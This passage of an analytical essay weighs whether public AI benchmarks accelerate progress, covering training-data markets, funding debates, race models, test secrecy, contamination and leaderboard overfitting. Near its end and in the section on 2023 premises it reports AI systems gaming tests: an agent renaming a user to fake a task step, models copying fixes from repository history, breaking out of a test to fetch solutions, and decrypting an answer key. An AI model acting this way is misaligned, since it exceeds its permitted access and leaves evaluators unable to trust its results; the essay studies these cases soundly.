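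Kwa's other signs are harder to use. METR would know if companies were asking it for advice, but roadmaps and sales negotiations are mostly private. The signs would also show only a measure's largest effect, and a measure that mainly informs the public could still bring powerful AI somewhat closer.

According to Epoch AI, the growth rate of its own capability index nearly doubled in April 2024, and progress on METR's time horizon measure accelerated by 40% in October 2024. METR didn't publish the time horizon until March 2025, so its publication can't have caused either change. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. These dates don't rule out an effect on progress since March 2025.

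METR also made some choices that weaken the chart as a target. Kwa said it publishes no leaderboard, does not colour models by company, discussed risks in the original paper, and keeps many tasks private, though mainly to protect the test. METR could go further by publishing results less often, seeking less publicity or making a worse benchmark. Kwa found none of these options appealing at the time but said that could change.

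### Do developers already have enough benchmarks?

Defenders of public benchmarks often argue that developers have plenty of their own tests, so they learn little from one more. In the discussion with Kwa, an employee of a leading developer made a similar argument, writing that the company had its own reasons, unrelated to METR's benchmark, to care about long tasks and AI research.

Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index is good evidence for this view. Epoch AI built the public index to compare models across periods too long for any single benchmark to stay useful. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and fits them so that

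expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as results from other models connect their benchmarks.

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software and added its own tests. hugobowne's *Epoch AI* summarizes material from the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, for Claude Mythos Preview. The summary describes an index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A company with that many private tests would probably find a weakness before an outside evaluator did.

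The private tests also seem to contain information that the public ones lack. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. His best guess is that Anthropic's version has more coding and agentic tasks. Outsiders can't check this. Even the scores are hard to get; abstatisticalconsulting had to read them off a plot for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

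But the same index shows that public work can be useful even to a developer that has hundreds of tests. Epoch AI supplied the method, the software and most of the models in the dataset. Without these, Anthropic could have built its own index, but that would have taken time, and it would have had fewer other models to compare its own with.

Anthropic has since used the index to measure how fast it is improving. hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the company fits two straight lines to its scores over time, one before a break and one after, and compares their slopes. For example, if the index went from rising 10 points a year to rising 19, the ratio would be 1.9. METR reported that ratio in November 2026 for progress since October 2025, after an investigation inside the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of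 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in development. If so, public benchmarks can account for only a small part of it, though they may have helped make those AI systems good at research.

Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that confidential data could speed up other developers. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed evidence included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. So at least one leading developer thinks rivals could gain from knowing what holds its research back. A benchmark score reveals much less, but it can also indicate where the difficulty lies.

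OpenAI also measures task length, using real work by its own staff. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) reports that in this data, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Such data is more useful than METR's chart to a company deciding what to improve. METR (2026) acknowledges that outsiders have trouble keeping up. Anything a computer can grade can become a training environment, so a test must be more realistic than the developers' own environments to avoid overestimating real-world ability.

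The argument from internal benchmarks is therefore strong for the largest developers and for software, where they have the most data and the most reason to look for weaknesses. It is weaker for small developers and for subjects in which a good test needs rare experts. For example, a developer may not know that its model is bad at reading old land registers until someone builds a test for it.

### The market for training environments

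Developers have also spent heavily on tasks from outside suppliers, so their own collections evidently don't meet all their needs. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that more than half of training work at the data company Scale AI involved reinforcement learning by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Annualised revenue at Fleet, a startup that sells training environments, grew from $1 million to more than $60 million within about a year, according to The Information.

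Mercor, which began as a hiring service and now organises experts to train and test models, is much larger. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) reports revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers. Mercor paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to the experts. In July it bought Deeptune, according to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026). Deeptune builds simulated workplaces where models can practise, and Fortune (2026) quotes its founder predicting that such environments will become the core of the data business. By November investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, according to *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (PYMNTS, 2026).

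These figures cover many kinds of data, and nobody seems to have a reliable total for environments alone. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cited an estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but found no separate figure for environments.

Some suppliers sell training data aimed at what models can't yet do. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* offers datasets built around "a specific, measurable model weakness", using tasks that the best models still fail. One collection of command-line tasks is called Terminal Bench, like the public benchmark. Scale AI also publishes benchmarks, and says it keeps their test sets separate from the data it sells. Even so, a low score on a public test helps a supplier sell similar training tasks, and the developer that buys them doesn't need to find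 its own experts.

Buyers of training data have become more careful. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on Chinese and American data companies, describes developers training models with and without a purchased dataset to see what it adds, and blacklisting suppliers whose data turns out to be poor. It also mentions claims that some companies buy questions to raise their leaderboard rankings.

### Mechanize

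In April 2025 three Epoch AI researchers, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, left to start Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data for automating the whole economy. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI. Mechanize now sells environments for software work to leading developers. Like good benchmarks, these environments need graders that are fair, consistent and hard to cheat. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) reports that one engineer spends about a week on each task, mostly on getting the grader right.

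People in the AI safety community reacted angrily. Philanthropists had paid Epoch AI to help the world understand AI trends, and the founders were now using what they had learned there to speed up AI. One critic called Barnett a traitor. A more careful complaint was that forecasting and evaluation groups benefit from hiring people who disagree about the risks and sharing information with them freely, but that this becomes difficult if staff may leave to profit from faster AI. Another critic pointed out that governments often restrict the jobs officials can take after leaving office, partly to avoid the appearance of impropriety.

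Barnett replied that Mechanize was new and separately funded, and that no donations had gone into it. He said it did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that supported him had never mentioned slowing down AI, and he saw no reason why past donors should restrict an employee's later career. Some critics thought the word "meaningful" could still allow a lot of use, but they offered no evidence that Mechanize had taken anything from Epoch AI.

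The founders also disagree that faster AI is bad. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reports Barnett's view that automation is justified if the gain in society's wealth outweighs the harm from lost jobs. At the time, he expected full automation of computer work to take 10 to 20 years, and his co-founders expected 20 to 30.

In August 2026 Google was in talks to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology for more than $1.5 billion. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购* (2026) reports that Besiroglu and more than ten engineers had moved to Google DeepMind by September. The price under discussion suggests how much a developer will pay for people who can find what models get wrong and turn it into graded tasks. Evaluators train such people even if they keep every test problem secret. How much these hires sped up AI progress depends on whether Google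 could have found equally good people elsewhere, which is hard for outsiders to know.

### Benchmarks for protective skills

If benchmarks attract effort, evaluators could try to direct it toward skills that protect people. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, proposes benchmarks for such skills, including defending computer networks, preparing for pandemics, checking facts and doing AI safety research. It estimates that about half the evaluations in major model releases cover general capabilities and the other half cover dangerous ones, leaving few that measure protective skills.

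BlueDot Impact gives an example from vaccine development. The model receives the genome of a new pathogen and has to find the ten most relevant earlier papers and rank them by their usefulness for a vaccine. A marking scheme scores the list, so the task could also serve as a training environment. To find more tasks, BlueDot Impact suggests asking safety researchers to spend two weeks writing down every time an AI tool fails them. It thinks two people could build a first batch in a month, and that developers might pay for about 100 problems.

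The proposal works only if outside benchmarks influence what developers do. Anyone who dismisses the worry about METR because developers already have enough tests should also expect a vaccine benchmark to have little effect, unless developers would otherwise neglect vaccines. Developers might plausibly neglect some protective skills because fewer customers would pay for them. A developer can sell an AI that programs better to almost any company, but disease surveillance has few customers.

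Choosing the skills is difficult because many useful ones are general. BlueDot Impact warns against general capabilities "dressed up in safety language". It counts better Python programming as general, but skill with TransformerLens, a software library for studying the inside of language models, as specific to safety. Even these skills can overlap, since a model that gets better at using the library may also get better at Python. Some protective skills are also close to harmful ones. One independent benchmark author has a test that measures how well models resist disinformation and how well they produce it, and would welcome higher scores only for resisting it.

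## Weighing public knowledge against faster progress

A benchmark that brings powerful AI somewhat closer may still be worth publishing if it helps people prepare. Funders and evaluators faced this question in 2023, when they had to decide how much to reveal about agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps.

### Christiano's case for sharing

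Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team called ARC Evals. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued that the team should share its tasks, its results and its observations of what agents do well and badly. He also favored sharing small improvements in agent design where these were hard to separate from the results. The team was more cautious, and left the transcripts and the details of the agents out of its report on GPT-4 and Claude, published around the same time.

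Christiano's argument begins with the benefits of understanding what AI can do. A company decides how heavily to guard a model against theft by estimating the harm a thief could do with it, so it will protect the model too little if it underestimates the model's capabilities. Even a careful company can make this mistake, for instance by assuming that its model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to what AI can do, and unless a dramatic accident came first, Christiano expected evidence about capabilities to affect policy more than investment or researchers' interest. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

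He accepted that the same evidence could attract investment and show researchers what to fix, but expected these effects to be small. People who build language models already know them well, so published results mostly inform outsiders. Companies were also working so hard on AI that they were running short of chips and trained researchers, so more enthusiasm would add little. He also did not think that progress depended much on knowing models' weaknesses in detail. For example, chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release.

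Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harms. At that ratio, if better understanding reduced the risk by 20%, faster progress would raise it by only 2 to 4%. He had no data behind the ratio. The benefits are harder to check than the harms, because they arise only if companies and governments learn something from the results and then act on it.

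### A day now against a day later

Christiano thought it was especially good to be open about agents, partly because he considered them a safe way to build powerful AI. A person can read an agent's plan and its individual steps. If agents work well, developers can also reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model, which he thought less likely to deceive them.

His other reason was what he called an overhang. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on agents, many easy improvements would remain, and someone could make them all quickly once agents became profitable. Making them early would leave fewer for later, when progress might be more dangerous.

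He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, and he was open to anything from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about two days now, because researchers could study failures in systems much like the dangerous ones. If r is the number of days returned and v is the value of a later day, the net effect, measured in present days, is

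net effect = r × v − 1.

| Days returned later (r) | Their value if v = 2 | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.0 (a loss) |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 (break-even) |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.8 (a gain) |

His central guesses therefore cancel out exactly, so a small change in either one would make the net effect positive or negative. Christiano thought a later day could be worth much more than two earlier days, especially for policy. If v is 4, getting back half a day gives a net gain of one day, and the break-even point falls to a quarter of a day.

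The number of days returned can also be negative. If every part of AI moved forward by one day, powerful AI would arrive one day sooner and no days would be returned, so Christiano put the average across all kinds of progress at zero. He expected neglected areas to be above that average, since they can still expand easily, and areas with heavy investment to be below it. At r = −0.2 and v = 2, the loss is 1.4 days.

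This calculation covers only the effect on timing and leaves out the benefits of better understanding, so sharing could be worthwhile even if none of the lost time were regained. Christiano was unsure whether faster progress on agents was good or bad overall, and he strongly discouraged people from working on it as a way to improve safety.

### Cotra's survey

Christiano believed that most AI safety researchers supported sharing, and wrote that he would become more sceptical if a majority turned out to oppose it. In September 2023, Ajeya Cotra asked 47 of them a closely related question. Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted to fund harder agent benchmarks and other research on AI's practical effects. She expected this to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits would outweigh that.

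Cotra was worried about the "unilateralist's curse". If ten funders each judge a risky project separately and any one of them can start it, the most optimistic may go ahead even though the other nine think it harmful. She wanted to know whether she was the most optimistic funder in this case.

Thirty of the 47 people asked replied. Leaving aside other uses for the money, 11 were positive about the programme, 14 leaned positive, 4 had no idea and 1 leaned negative. Their first instincts were more divided, with 16 liking the idea and 11 feeling torn. Even if the other 17 people had all been opposed, 25 of the 47, or 53%, would still have been positive or leaned positive.

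That majority comes from one community, because Cotra chose senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is much more pessimistic than most. Of the respondents, 25 rated the independence of their views at 4 or 5 out of 5. The survey is decent evidence of what this group thought, but not of what other AI researchers or the public thought.

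The way Cotra asked may also have raised support. Her email explained why she favoured the programme, and the answers weren't anonymous. One critic said an independent party should have run the survey because Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field. Christiano, one of the respondents, is her husband. Cotra disclosed the marriage and barred ARC Evals from applying for the money.

Nate Soares of MIRI answered "no idea". He thought benchmarks might miss the real dangers and give people a false sense of security. He also thought even a good warning would be of little use, because nobody had a workable plan for responding to one. He would have preferred that the effort go into hard limits on AI capabilities.

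Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, leaned positive, but his answer depended on how much advanced agent research the money would support. He thought spending $5 million to train leading models on a wide range of games would be bad, but that training runs costing less than $1 million were probably good on balance.

The instruction to ignore other uses of the money left out a serious objection, which is that a programme could be better than nothing and still displace more useful work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the strongest supporters, thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. By a later count, 68% of Open Philanthropy's $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, and its other technical safety funding had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

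### The OpenDevin complaint

Open Philanthropy spent $25 million on agent benchmarks because existing tests had not settled the argument about AI's dangers. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts who were worried about those dangers and experts who were sceptical of them made the same predictions about scores on MATH and MMLU. Open Philanthropy therefore asked for tasks so realistic and consequential that a high score would alarm sceptical experts and a low score would reassure worried ones.

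The conflict between informing the public and helping developers was hard to avoid. The funder wanted to know, among other things, when agents could replace people in common professions or greatly speed up AI research. Developers want agents that can do both, so the benchmarks that are most informative for the public could also be very attractive targets for developers.

Open Philanthropy's rules excluded projects whose main aim was to build a better agent. But every applicant had to test at least one agent on the new tasks, and Open Philanthropy accepted that some would improve an agent's design in the process.

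In July 2024, defun objected in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* that at least two grants had gone to professors who build agents. One was Open Philanthropy's grant of $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a software benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan. The other was $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon University for a benchmark led by Graham Neubig, a co-founder of All Hands AI, which was developing OpenDevin, an open-source agent that writes software.

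Open Philanthropy gave the money to the university for a benchmark of web-based tasks done by software engineers, managers and accountants. The record does not show that the programme funded OpenDevin. The grant appears to have led to *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a simulated software firm with 175 tasks, which took 20 people about 3,000 hours to build. The paper's acknowledgements list a grant from Open Philanthropy.

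The benchmark and the agent were still closely connected. The researchers used OpenDevin, by then renamed OpenHands, as their main test agent, and their results were useful to anyone trying to improve it. For example, they found that it often got stuck because it couldn't close a welcome message in a file-sharing program. *OpenHands* (2024), the paper that presents the agent, says the platform speeds up both research on agents and their use.

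Training data is a stronger example for the critics. Yang and colleagues, several of them at Princeton, thank Open Philanthropy among the funders of SWE-smith, though they don't say which grant. They released its training tasks to help others build stronger open models. If the benchmark programme paid for any of it, the money supported work on improving models as well as measuring them.

One reply to defun was that developers would have targeted some other benchmark anyway, while the public had few good sources of information about agents. *TheAgentCompany* offers some evidence on both points. The best model completed only 30% of the tasks, which showed limits that readers could not have seen from easier tests. Models also did better at software than at seemingly easier office work. The researchers suspected that developers had concentrated on programming because of well-known coding benchmarks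 and plentiful public code. If so, benchmarks do influence which skills improve first.

### Would public scores make rivals careless?

Publishing capabilities could also increase danger without speeding up research, by leading competitors to cut corners on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled races in which the side with the better performance always wins, and found that those between bitter rivals are more dangerous when each knows the other's strength. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, later added luck and got a different result.

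In their model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with a research capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety costs a unit of performance, so that its performance is k = x − s. The probability that state 1 wins is

P = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a lead in performance counts compared with luck. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50.

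The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. If it works, the winner's payoff is 1 and the loser's is 1 − η. After a disaster, both get 0. The number η measures enmity. At η = 1, a state considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the states learn that they are far apart, the weaker one has little to gain from taking risks and the stronger one can be careful. If they learn that they are close, each may sacrifice safety for a small lead. In the extreme case where luck plays no part, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.9 gives complete safety.

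When luck matters more, a small lead is worth less, so even closely matched rivals have little reason to take risks. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot (η = 0.9, μ = 1.44), public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that.

Secrecy is also dangerous, because a state that wrongly thinks it is behind may rush. The researchers cite the missile race of the 1950s, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the Americans discovered the mistake in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4.

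The model also includes a case in which neither state knows even its own capability. This case is always at least as safe as private knowledge, and for many settings it is the safest of all. But AI developers test their own systems, so they would still know their own capability if results were kept from the public.

In a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI companies publish their capabilities and still invest in safety, which is hard to explain if the race is highly decisive. They also warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

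In this model, publication only reveals capabilities that are already fixed, so it can't attract investors, show a developer what to improve or persuade a government to act. The result supports one part of Christiano's case, that public knowledge need not make competitors more reckless, but has no bearing on his ratio of 5 to 10. Open Philanthropy helped fund the paper, so the paper is not wholly independent of the benchmark programme.

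The conclusion could change as AI matures. The researchers expect a race to become more decisive once people know what it takes to win. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the Americans could forecast their remaining work accurately, and they began to put speed ahead of safety. The paper describes human-level AI as decades away. If it is much closer, the model gives more reason for secrecy than it did in 2023. However, nobody has a reliable way to measure m for AI.

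### The 2023 premises in 2026

Christiano's description of agents has held up only in part. The steps agents take are still readable. For example, OpenHands logs every action the agent takes and what it observes in response, according to *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025). But developers now train the model on whole tasks instead of just connecting a general language model to tools, and much of the improvement comes from that training.

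In the SWE-smith experiment, Yang and colleagues ran their model in SWE-agent, a human-designed program that lets a model edit files and run commands, but most of the model's final score on SWE-bench Verified came from training. The trained agent in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* beat some systems with far larger models. Christiano had hoped that agents would get more out of weaker models. These agents did, but more through training on tasks than through a clearer division of the work.

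The difference matters for safety because reinforcement learning can reward steps a person would reject, as long as they lead to success. Christiano expected an agent to choose steps a person would approve of, because its model had learned to predict what people do. He thought agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking (earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader).

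An early sign of trouble appeared in *TheAgentCompany*, where an agent that couldn't find the right colleague to ask renamed another user after that colleague. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin recalled Cotra's prediction that models would scheme more once developers brought reinforcement learning back, and said this had definitely happened.

The overhang argument is weaker too. It depended on low investment in agents, and developers now spend heavily on training environments for them. By Christiano's rule, heavy investment pushes r, the number of days returned, towards zero or below. Some of the more valuable "later" days have probably arrived, which reduces the advantage of saving time for the future. If r is 0, a day of acceleration loses a full day whatever v is. The case for publishing agent benchmarks therefore depends much more on the value of the information.

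Public measurements of AI capabilities may have become more valuable. Cotra wrote that performance on tasks lasting a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. If someone who followed AI agents closely was surprised, legislators probably needed the measurements even more. Her remark doesn't show whether public benchmarks contributed to the faster progress.

#### Published results and policy

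Limited evidence suggests that published results have changed policy. Wiblin described METR's work as very influential and widely read in policy circles. Cotra said two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, focus on transparency, including protection for whistleblowers. Neither claim shows that a benchmark score changed a legislator's mind. The laws are at least as consistent with legislators wanting information they weren't getting.

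Benchmarks have had a clearer effect on how companies assess their own models. Cotra's programme helped pay for Cybench, a test of skill at cyberattacks, and she said many standard evaluations now use it. This supports Christiano's claim that better measurement informs developers' precautions, though running a test doesn't oblige a company to act on the result.

Even the funder, Open Philanthropy, worried in a new call for proposals in 2025 that evaluation methods weren't yet mature enough to give governments and society the measurements they need.

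Cotra no longer expects benchmarks to be enough. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she said that benchmarks saturate and harder ones replace them, without any score showing that a model is a threat to the world. She wants companies to report their best internal results every three months or so, whether or not they release a product, along with evidence of how much AI is speeding up their research. Companies don't treat benchmark scores as sensitive, but they have commercial reasons to hide how fast they are making discoveries.

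She would also prefer the evidence to be public, although giving it only to governments would be better than giving it to nobody. An agency with 10 or even 50 staff might struggle to interpret it quickly and then to convince everyone else. Outside experts can examine public evidence, and a well-known sceptic who changes their mind could persuade people who would not believe an official warning.

Soares's objection that nobody has a workable plan for responding still has force. Cotra proposes moving AI labour from building stronger AI to protecting society once it becomes clear that AI is rapidly improving itself. She concedes that this would be against the leading company's narrow interests, because a competitor could overtake it. A public warning could help companies agree to slow down together, but they would have to reach that agreement in the 6 to 18 months she thinks might remain.

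## Keeping test problems secret

Evaluators keep test problems secret mainly so that models can't answer them from memory. Secrecy probably does little to slow AI progress, because developers can use similar problems instead, as the many copies of SWE-bench showed.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early warning from Codeforces, a programming-contest website, where GPT-4 solved all ten older problems it was given but none of ten recent ones. The recent problems may have been harder, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

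Some researchers use economic models to explain why secrecy should help. The evaluator sets the test, and the developer then decides where to spend its effort. A developer that knows every question can prepare for only those questions, but if they are drawn at random from a large hidden pool, it has to prepare for the whole subject. In one model, the evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting the skills, so the developer works on both. This works better than full openness only under certain assumptions, for example that the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does.

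All of these arguments assume that the problems stay hidden, which is hard to achieve.

### Solutions already on the web

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers check each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500. The score became a standard figure in release announcements. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting the score, and urged other developers to do the same.

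OpenAI first became suspicious of its own model, GPT-5.2, because it had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, which involved the software project Django, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description did not specify. The model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the setting from a later version of Django.

To check for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorized, and could change its approach after every reply. GPT-5 could see the correct fix, so another model checked the worst cases of contamination to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems. Gemini did this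 in one case when given only the problem's ID.

This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. It doesn't show how many points this added to their scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate.

The benchmark also had faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, for instance by requiring a function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for changes the description left out.

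Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wasn't trained on the solutions would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score was already 80.9%. Near that limit, a model that has memorized the original fixes has a large advantage, because it can reproduce the details that the faulty tests require.

Keeping SWE-bench Verified secret would not have prevented this contamination. The fixes were on the web before anyone turned them into a test, so a developer that trains on open-source code for ordinary reasons would pick them up. OpenAI now favours problems that experts write privately from scratch, which cost far more to produce.

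In the meantime, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that Scale AI built, also from software projects' histories. The same questioning found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it, and no model could recite a complete fix. But OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July after finding that many of the benchmark's problems were faulty too, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

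### Questions recorded during a test

When an evaluator tests a closed model, the developer receives the test problems, even those that an expert wrote from scratch and never published. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, a US college entrance exam. Students forget most of the questions and can't easily share the rest, but an AI company can record every question exactly.

Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, tried to measure how much test material researchers had given OpenAI in this way. They searched for papers that tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between late November 2022 and early October 2023, and found 212. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to train on conversations in ChatGPT's web interface, but not on data sent through its programming interface. Ninety of the papers, or 42%, used the web interface. Together they exposed about 4.7 million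 samples from 263 benchmarks.

Some researchers had also sent the correct answers. Even without the answers, a question with clear instructions can be more useful for training than the same question mixed in with other web text.

The 4.7 million figure is the number of samples OpenAI was allowed to use, and nobody outside the company knows how many of them went into training. It is also partly an estimate, because Balloccu and colleagues assumed that researchers had used a whole dataset unless their paper said otherwise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* cites the figure as the number of samples the models were trained on, which goes beyond the evidence.

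The programming interface is safer, but its safety still depends on the company keeping its promises. ARC Prize requires companies not to keep its semi-private problems, and it takes other precautions too. It turns off web search, since a model's search queries could put the problems on the web. It tests commercial models only from companies whose interfaces earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers push these companies to build models that work well in general. It also releases a new version about once a year.

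ARC Prize also tracks the gap between scores on its public and semi-private problems. If the gap narrows over time, the semi-private problems may have leaked or developers may have tuned their models to them. The gap would also narrow if models became able to solve nearly all the problems in both sets, so a narrowing gap is hard to interpret once scores are high.

The fully private set for ARC-AGI-2 has 120 problems, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as "theoretically free from leakage". ARC Prize uses them for the final scores in its competition, so they provide no check on the leading commercial models.

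### Scores that reveal the answers

An evaluator who reveals only scores still gives away a little information with each one. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) works out how much this matters for contests on Kaggle, a website where entrants submit lists of answers and see each list's score.

Suppose a test has n yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and an entrant submits k lists. If the entrant prepares all the lists before seeing any score, luck has a limited effect. The chance that at least one score differs from its true value by more than ε is at most

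2k × e^(−2ε²n).

The largest error therefore grows very slowly, roughly as √(log k / n). Going from 10 lists to 1,000 less than doubles it.

The error grows much faster if the entrant uses earlier scores to choose later answers. Blum and Hardt describe an entrant who submits k random lists of answers, keeps those with at least half the answers right, and answers each question by majority vote among those lists. On average, the kept lists have slightly more right answers than wrong ones, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows as √(k/n), even though the entrant knows nothing about the subject.

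Blum and Hardt tried this with n = 4,000. If the entrant submits 1,000 random lists, about 500 will score at least 50%, averaging about 50.6%. A majority vote of those 500 would score about 61%, compared with about 52.6% for the luckiest single list. Both would score 50% on new questions. Rounding the scores hardly helps, because the result holds even if each reported score is wrong by up to 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points here.

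Blum and Hardt's solution, called the Ladder, tells the entrant less. It reports a new score only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is η, the reported score can rise only about 1/η times before it reaches 100%. The whole series of replies therefore contains little information, however many lists the entrant submits. With a suitable margin, the error is at most of the order of

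(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The error now grows with the logarithm of k instead of the square root of k. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can get the error below the order of √(log k / n), which leaves only a little room for improvement.

In the same example, a version of the Ladder that calculates its own margin would require an improvement of about 1.1 percentage points. If the first list scored 50%, about one random list in 13 would beat it by that much. The next improvement would need a score of about 52.6%, which a random list reaches about once in 2,000 tries. After 1,000 submissions, the entrant would probably have seen the score change only once or twice, and would have two or three useful lists to combine instead of 500.

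Real entrants rarely do this much damage. Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams and found little overfitting. The Ladder would have ranked the teams almost the same way. They suggest that entrants who only check whether a new version clearly beats their last one are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

The method is weaker against an entrant with several accounts, each of which receives its own scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

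Capability benchmarks are less exposed to this in some ways, because random guesses almost never solve a problem with an open answer and evaluators usually test only a few versions of a model. But many have only a few hundred problems, and a developer that keeps whichever version scores best is doing a mild form of the same thing. For this reason, ARC Prize tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool.

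An evaluator could apply the Ladder to AI models, but the public would lose some information. If a company's new model did worse than its last one, the Ladder would repeat the old score.

### Models that look up the answers

A model with web access can find a solution during the test, even if it never saw the problem in training. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of this contamination. Suppose a model searches for the invented problem about multiples of 6 and 10. In the mildest case, the results include a web address that names the benchmark, which can lead the model to the benchmark's own files. In a more serious case, it finds the page the writer based the problem on, which makes the answer easier to work out. In the worst case, it finds the question with the answer, 200, and can copy it.

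Similar copying can happen in software tests, because a project's files can include a record of later changes. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied existing fixes from these records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Models sometimes go much further to get the answers. Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models taking the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym obtained test solutions from the database of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model recovered the answer key to BrowseComp while taking the test.

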